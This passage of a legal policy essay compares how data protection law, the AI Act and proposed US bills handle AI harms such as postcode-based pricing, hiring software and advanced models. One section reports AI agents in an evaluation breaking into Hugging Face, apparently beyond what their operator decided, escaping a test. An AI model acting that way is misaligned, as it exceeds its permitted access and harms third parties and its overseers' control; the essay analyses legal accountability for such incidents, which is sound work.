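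Other laws leave gaps here too. Discrimination law usually protects characteristics such as ethnicity and sex, so it helps only if the postcode is a proxy for one of them. In another of Zuiderveen Borgesius's examples, an online shop charges more to people who use a certain web browser, but browser choice is not a protected characteristic. The AI Act restricts predictions that an individual will commit a crime, but not predictions of crime on a street, and its high-risk list does not include furniture delivery.

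The assumption that AI causes harm through data about identifiable people therefore fails in this case, and so does the claim that data protection law is a template for AI law. Hesse's 1970 law covered the state's computer data whether or not they were about a person, but its main duty was to keep the data secure, which would not have restored anyone's deliveries. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests considering separate rules for each sector. An insurance law, for instance, could limit how much premiums depend on a postcode, whether or not the insurer used AI or held any personal data.

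### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The GDPR requires Hugging Face to protect the personal data it holds about users in Europe. If the agents reached such data, the company may also have had to report the breach.

OpenAI's duties are less clear. If its agents copied personal data, an authority would have to determine who decided why and how to copy it. OpenAI decided to run the evaluation but apparently not to attack Hugging Face, and software cannot be a controller. A court might well hold OpenAI responsible because it ran the agents, but that would be a new interpretation of a rule written for organisations whose computers only carry out their instructions.

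The more basic problem is that personal data had little to do with the danger. The break-in would have been nearly as alarming if Hugging Face had held no personal data, but the GDPR would not have applied. Its security rules protect personal data and do not require a developer to check whether its agents can break out of a test.

The AI Act comes closer, with duties on testing, security and serious incidents for the most capable models. But it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover an evaluation of an unreleased model. California instead sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, an argument that does not depend on whose data the agents saw.

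### Whether technology outruns the law

Some critics see little point in comparing laws in detail, because they think technology will overtake all of them. G'sell uses the GDPR to make this argument. Legislators write rules for the technology they know, but it changes faster than they can amend the rules, until some duties become impractical or even impossible to meet. Authorities and courts then improvise and reach different answers, which leaves everyone uncertain. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and less than seven years later ChatGPT had made the regulation's rules on accuracy and erasure very hard to apply.

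AI is changing fast. Wolff and her co-authors note that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and released a more capable model for it, GPT-4, in March 2023. McDougall had to revise *More Speed, Less Haste* several times because companies released GPT-4 and other new systems before the article was finished. If the cost of running hiring software fell tenfold every year, it would fall more than 20-fold during the 16 months by which the EU postponed its rules on that software.

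Some rules remain relevant despite fast progress, however. Rejecting applicants because they live far away is just as unfair when the software costs a twentieth as much. Rules that rely on a fact about technology, such as the AI Act's computing threshold, are the most vulnerable. Developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, which the threshold would then miss. It could also stop distinguishing dangerous models if too many ordinary ones exceed it. The legislators evidently expected this, since the Commission can adjust the threshold without a new statute.

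G'sell sees another partial answer in the AI Act's advisory bodies, a panel of independent scientists and a forum that includes companies, academics and civil society groups, but is unsure how well they will work. Better advice would not solve every problem with the pace of law. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI largely because the standards were late, and Ireland's long Facebook case concerned advertising that the company was already selling when the GDPR took effect. Both delays came from the way the law works and would have been a problem even if AI had not advanced.

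### American bills that start from the model

US legislators are considering rules that depend much less on data. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the publication Transformer, compares three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

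Under the SAFE AI draft, a platform in Hugging Face's position could have a claim against the developer even if the intruders never touched personal data. But the bills would do little for the job applicants or the residents of the postcode, because neither the ranking software nor the payment forecast needs an advanced model. Duties on models and duties on personal data address largely different harms, so a country that adopted only one kind would leave many of them unaddressed.

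Approval before release also resembles the permits that Sweden required for computer registers from 1973. The most advanced AI models are few and large, so permits suit them better than they suited Swedish payroll lists. But if costs fall, many more companies could run models as capable as those that only a few can offer in 2026. Sweden reduced its queue of applications by requiring permits only for the most worrying registers. That will be harder with AI, because a model that can break into other companies' computers is just as dangerous when it becomes cheap to run.
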